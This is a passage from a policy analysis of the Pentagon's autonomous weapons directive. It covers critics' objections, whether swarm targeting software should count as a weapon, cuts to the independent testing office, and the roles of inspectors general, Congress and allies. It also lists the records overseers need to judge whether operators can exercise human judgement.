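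### The critics and the Pentagon's reply

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive lets officials waive reviews, keeps the process secret and does not make clear who decides whether a weapon needs review. It also points out that the directive binds the Pentagon but not the CIA, which has used armed drones, and that the United States loses exclusive control over weapons it sells.

Other objections concern the wording. The goal in the 2012 text was to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while in the 2023 text it is "sufficient confidence" that they are. The new text also drops several uses of the word "control". Human Rights Watch fears that the revised definition of an unintended engagement covers force used against the wrong target but not other accidental harm. This fear seems overstated, because the definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so wreckage falling on a village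 could count even if every interceptor hit the right drone.

The Pentagon official at the January 2023 briefing said the new definition was meant to be broader. He said the department had removed "control" for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how it differed from judgement. Horowitz called the working group part of "good governance" and stressed that the approval requirements had not changed. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would make approval easier, since programme managers would know what they had to show.

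These replies address the wording better than the secrecy. A clear procedure can improve a review, but people outside the department cannot tell whether officials ever refuse a weapon or how often they use waivers. The laws on reports and waivers partly address the secrecy, because a few members of Congress can now find out. Those members would learn which weapons passed, but the laws do not require the reports to cover how well operators understood the weapons.

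### Is the targeting software a weapon?

The reviews depend on officials knowing what the weapon is. In a swarm this may be unclear, because one company may build the drones and another may write the software that assigns their targets. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in the CSIS paper that software should itself count as an autonomous weapon system if it can select targets and direct strikes without an operator, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. They want the Pentagon to build this software faster and start experimenting now, and they want the rules to cover the part of the system that makes the lethal decision.

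Suppose the convoy uses interceptors from two makers under a third company's targeting software. Each maker could say that its drone only flies to the target it receives. The software company could say that its product has no warhead, and the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. If everyone accepted these arguments, no one would submit the combination for review. Treating the software as a weapon would make someone responsible for it, and a major update could trigger a new review even if the drones stayed the same.

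The proposal could also leave reviewers with too many systems to examine and less time for the armed swarms. Bondar and Mande say their definition would cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That is broader than software that selects and engages targets by itself, and it might include a program that only ranks targets for a person to choose from.

Tan thinks the Pentagon should clarify the definitions rather than replace them. He wants it to state how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and which category covers new uses of AI, such as agents that plan operations. He concedes that autonomy may in the future lie mainly in a network of connected platforms, which would strain rules written for individual weapons.

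The existing text covers more than the makers' arguments suggest. Since a person must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, a drone that strikes whatever the software chooses is not semi-autonomous, whoever wrote the software. A clarification could close most of the gap by requiring reviewers to examine the drones and the targeting software together, and by naming the office that submits them. It should also treat a substantial change to the shared software as a change to every swarm that uses it. For the convoy, this would be nearly as effective as a new definition, without requiring review of every program that helps someone plan a strike.

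### Who could check that operators understand

#### The testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for the largest weapon programmes and any others the office chooses to oversee. The office's staff do not work for the service buying the weapon, so the office is the natural place to check operator trials independently.

The Pentagon's testing office has far fewer people than it did. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a staff cut of more than 50 per cent, according to Bertuca (2025), in *Senate defense committee seeks review of Hegseth's cuts to independent weapons testers*. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the department expected to save over $300 million a year. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* lists 82 civilian and 12 military staff before the order. Breaking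 Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, which presumably includes vacancies.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published in June 2026, found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Some staff now cover programmes outside their expertise. A halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure rooms made classified work harder. The next cut may be larger. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds.

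Swarms may be especially likely to escape this office's oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast purchasing route, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The directive requires realistic testing even for programmes the office doesn't oversee, but the evidence for those 95 or so stays mainly with the service.

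The public can also see less. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the office had pulled its public reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the annual reports were still on the site on 17 August, with no links to them, and posted its own copies.

#### The services and inspectors general

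The services can collect the best evidence because they have their own test teams, employ the operators and must certify the operators' training. But they also want the weapon, which gives them a conflict of interest. A service could reduce this conflict by having a unit that will not receive the swarm run the operator trials, and by barring the programme office from changing the scores.

According to Vincent, the organisers of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command are to confer with Congress by the end of December about purchasing and other powers like those of a military service. The directive requires the service secretaries, the head of special operations and the directors of defence agencies to certify operators. If the command starts buying swarms, that list should include it.

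Inspectors general investigate and audit from inside the department but do not report to the programme. The directive gives them no particular task, but they could sample fielded swarms and check whether each has its written exemption and whether the operators certified as trained can pass a test today. This would take far fewer people than overseeing every programme from the start.

#### Congress

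Congress can demand documents and withhold money. Besides the reports on reviews and waivers, the defence act for the 2024 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). None of these laws requires evidence about operators.

The Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would write the senior review into law, require weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

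Individual members have also asked questions, including six that the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) sent to Hegseth about the coming update. The letter was dated 12 June 2026 and gave him two weeks to answer. The questions covered friendly fire, enemy manipulation, harm to civilians in host countries, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to civilian harm. The office expressed concern about any revision that curtails human judgement, but did not ask how the Pentagon measures whether operators can exercise it.

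Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, raised that point in September as a witness at a congressional human-rights hearing on military AI. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*), and doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time to stop it. Trials that plant errors for operators to catch could test this, and a committee could ask for the results.

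#### Allies

The directive gives an ally that hosts or borrows the interceptors no right to see their test results, but the ally has some bargaining power. Gallego warned that an accident could lead a host government to restrict American bases or flights, and he asked whether allies are briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. Before granting permission, a government could require evidence specific to local conditions, such as how often operators correctly recognised that country's aircraft.

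### The records each overseer needs

| Overseer | What it has to find out | Records to request |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers and working group | Whether the display lets people exercise judgement | Concept list, with the concepts that designers rejected and why; operator test scores |
| Testing office | Whether the trials were realistic | Scores for each operator and condition; every trial started; correction logs with the recordings |
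| Service | Whether operators are still competent and the model still works | Recent test scores; correction logs from missions; change history |
| Inspectors general | Whether the paperwork matches the weapon in use | Exemption record or approval; change history since then; training certificates |
| Congress | Whether the system of approval works | Numbers of reviews, refusals and waivers; summary scores; near misses |
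| Allies | Whether the swarm is safe around their people and aircraft | Concept list; test scores for local aircraft and terrain; notice of changes |

A change history should record each software version, the reason for the change, the tests repeated, and the name of the person who decided that no new review was necessary. A correction log should show the value the model predicted, the value the operator entered, how many interceptors received the correction, and what the aircraft turned out to be.

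The log does not record errors that nobody noticed. Suppose the interceptors make 1,000 identifications and get 20 wrong, and the operator corrects eight of those and changes nothing else. The log shows eight good corrections and no bad ones, but 12 errors remain among the other 992. An auditor who compares a random 200 of those with the recordings has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Without such a sample, the auditor cannot tell from a short log whether the swarm performed well or the operator was inattentive.

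Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who had a list of the aircraft that the model confuses would know what to imitate. Cleared staff should see those details, and the public should see the total numbers of reviews held, waivers granted and weapons refused, which would help an enemy very little.

Overseers also need records of near misses. If an operator changes the surveillance drone's label from "attacker" to "friendly" one second before an interceptor reaches it, nobody has to write an accident report. The Senate's proposed repository would include near misses, and it should record that correction because another operator might not make it in time.
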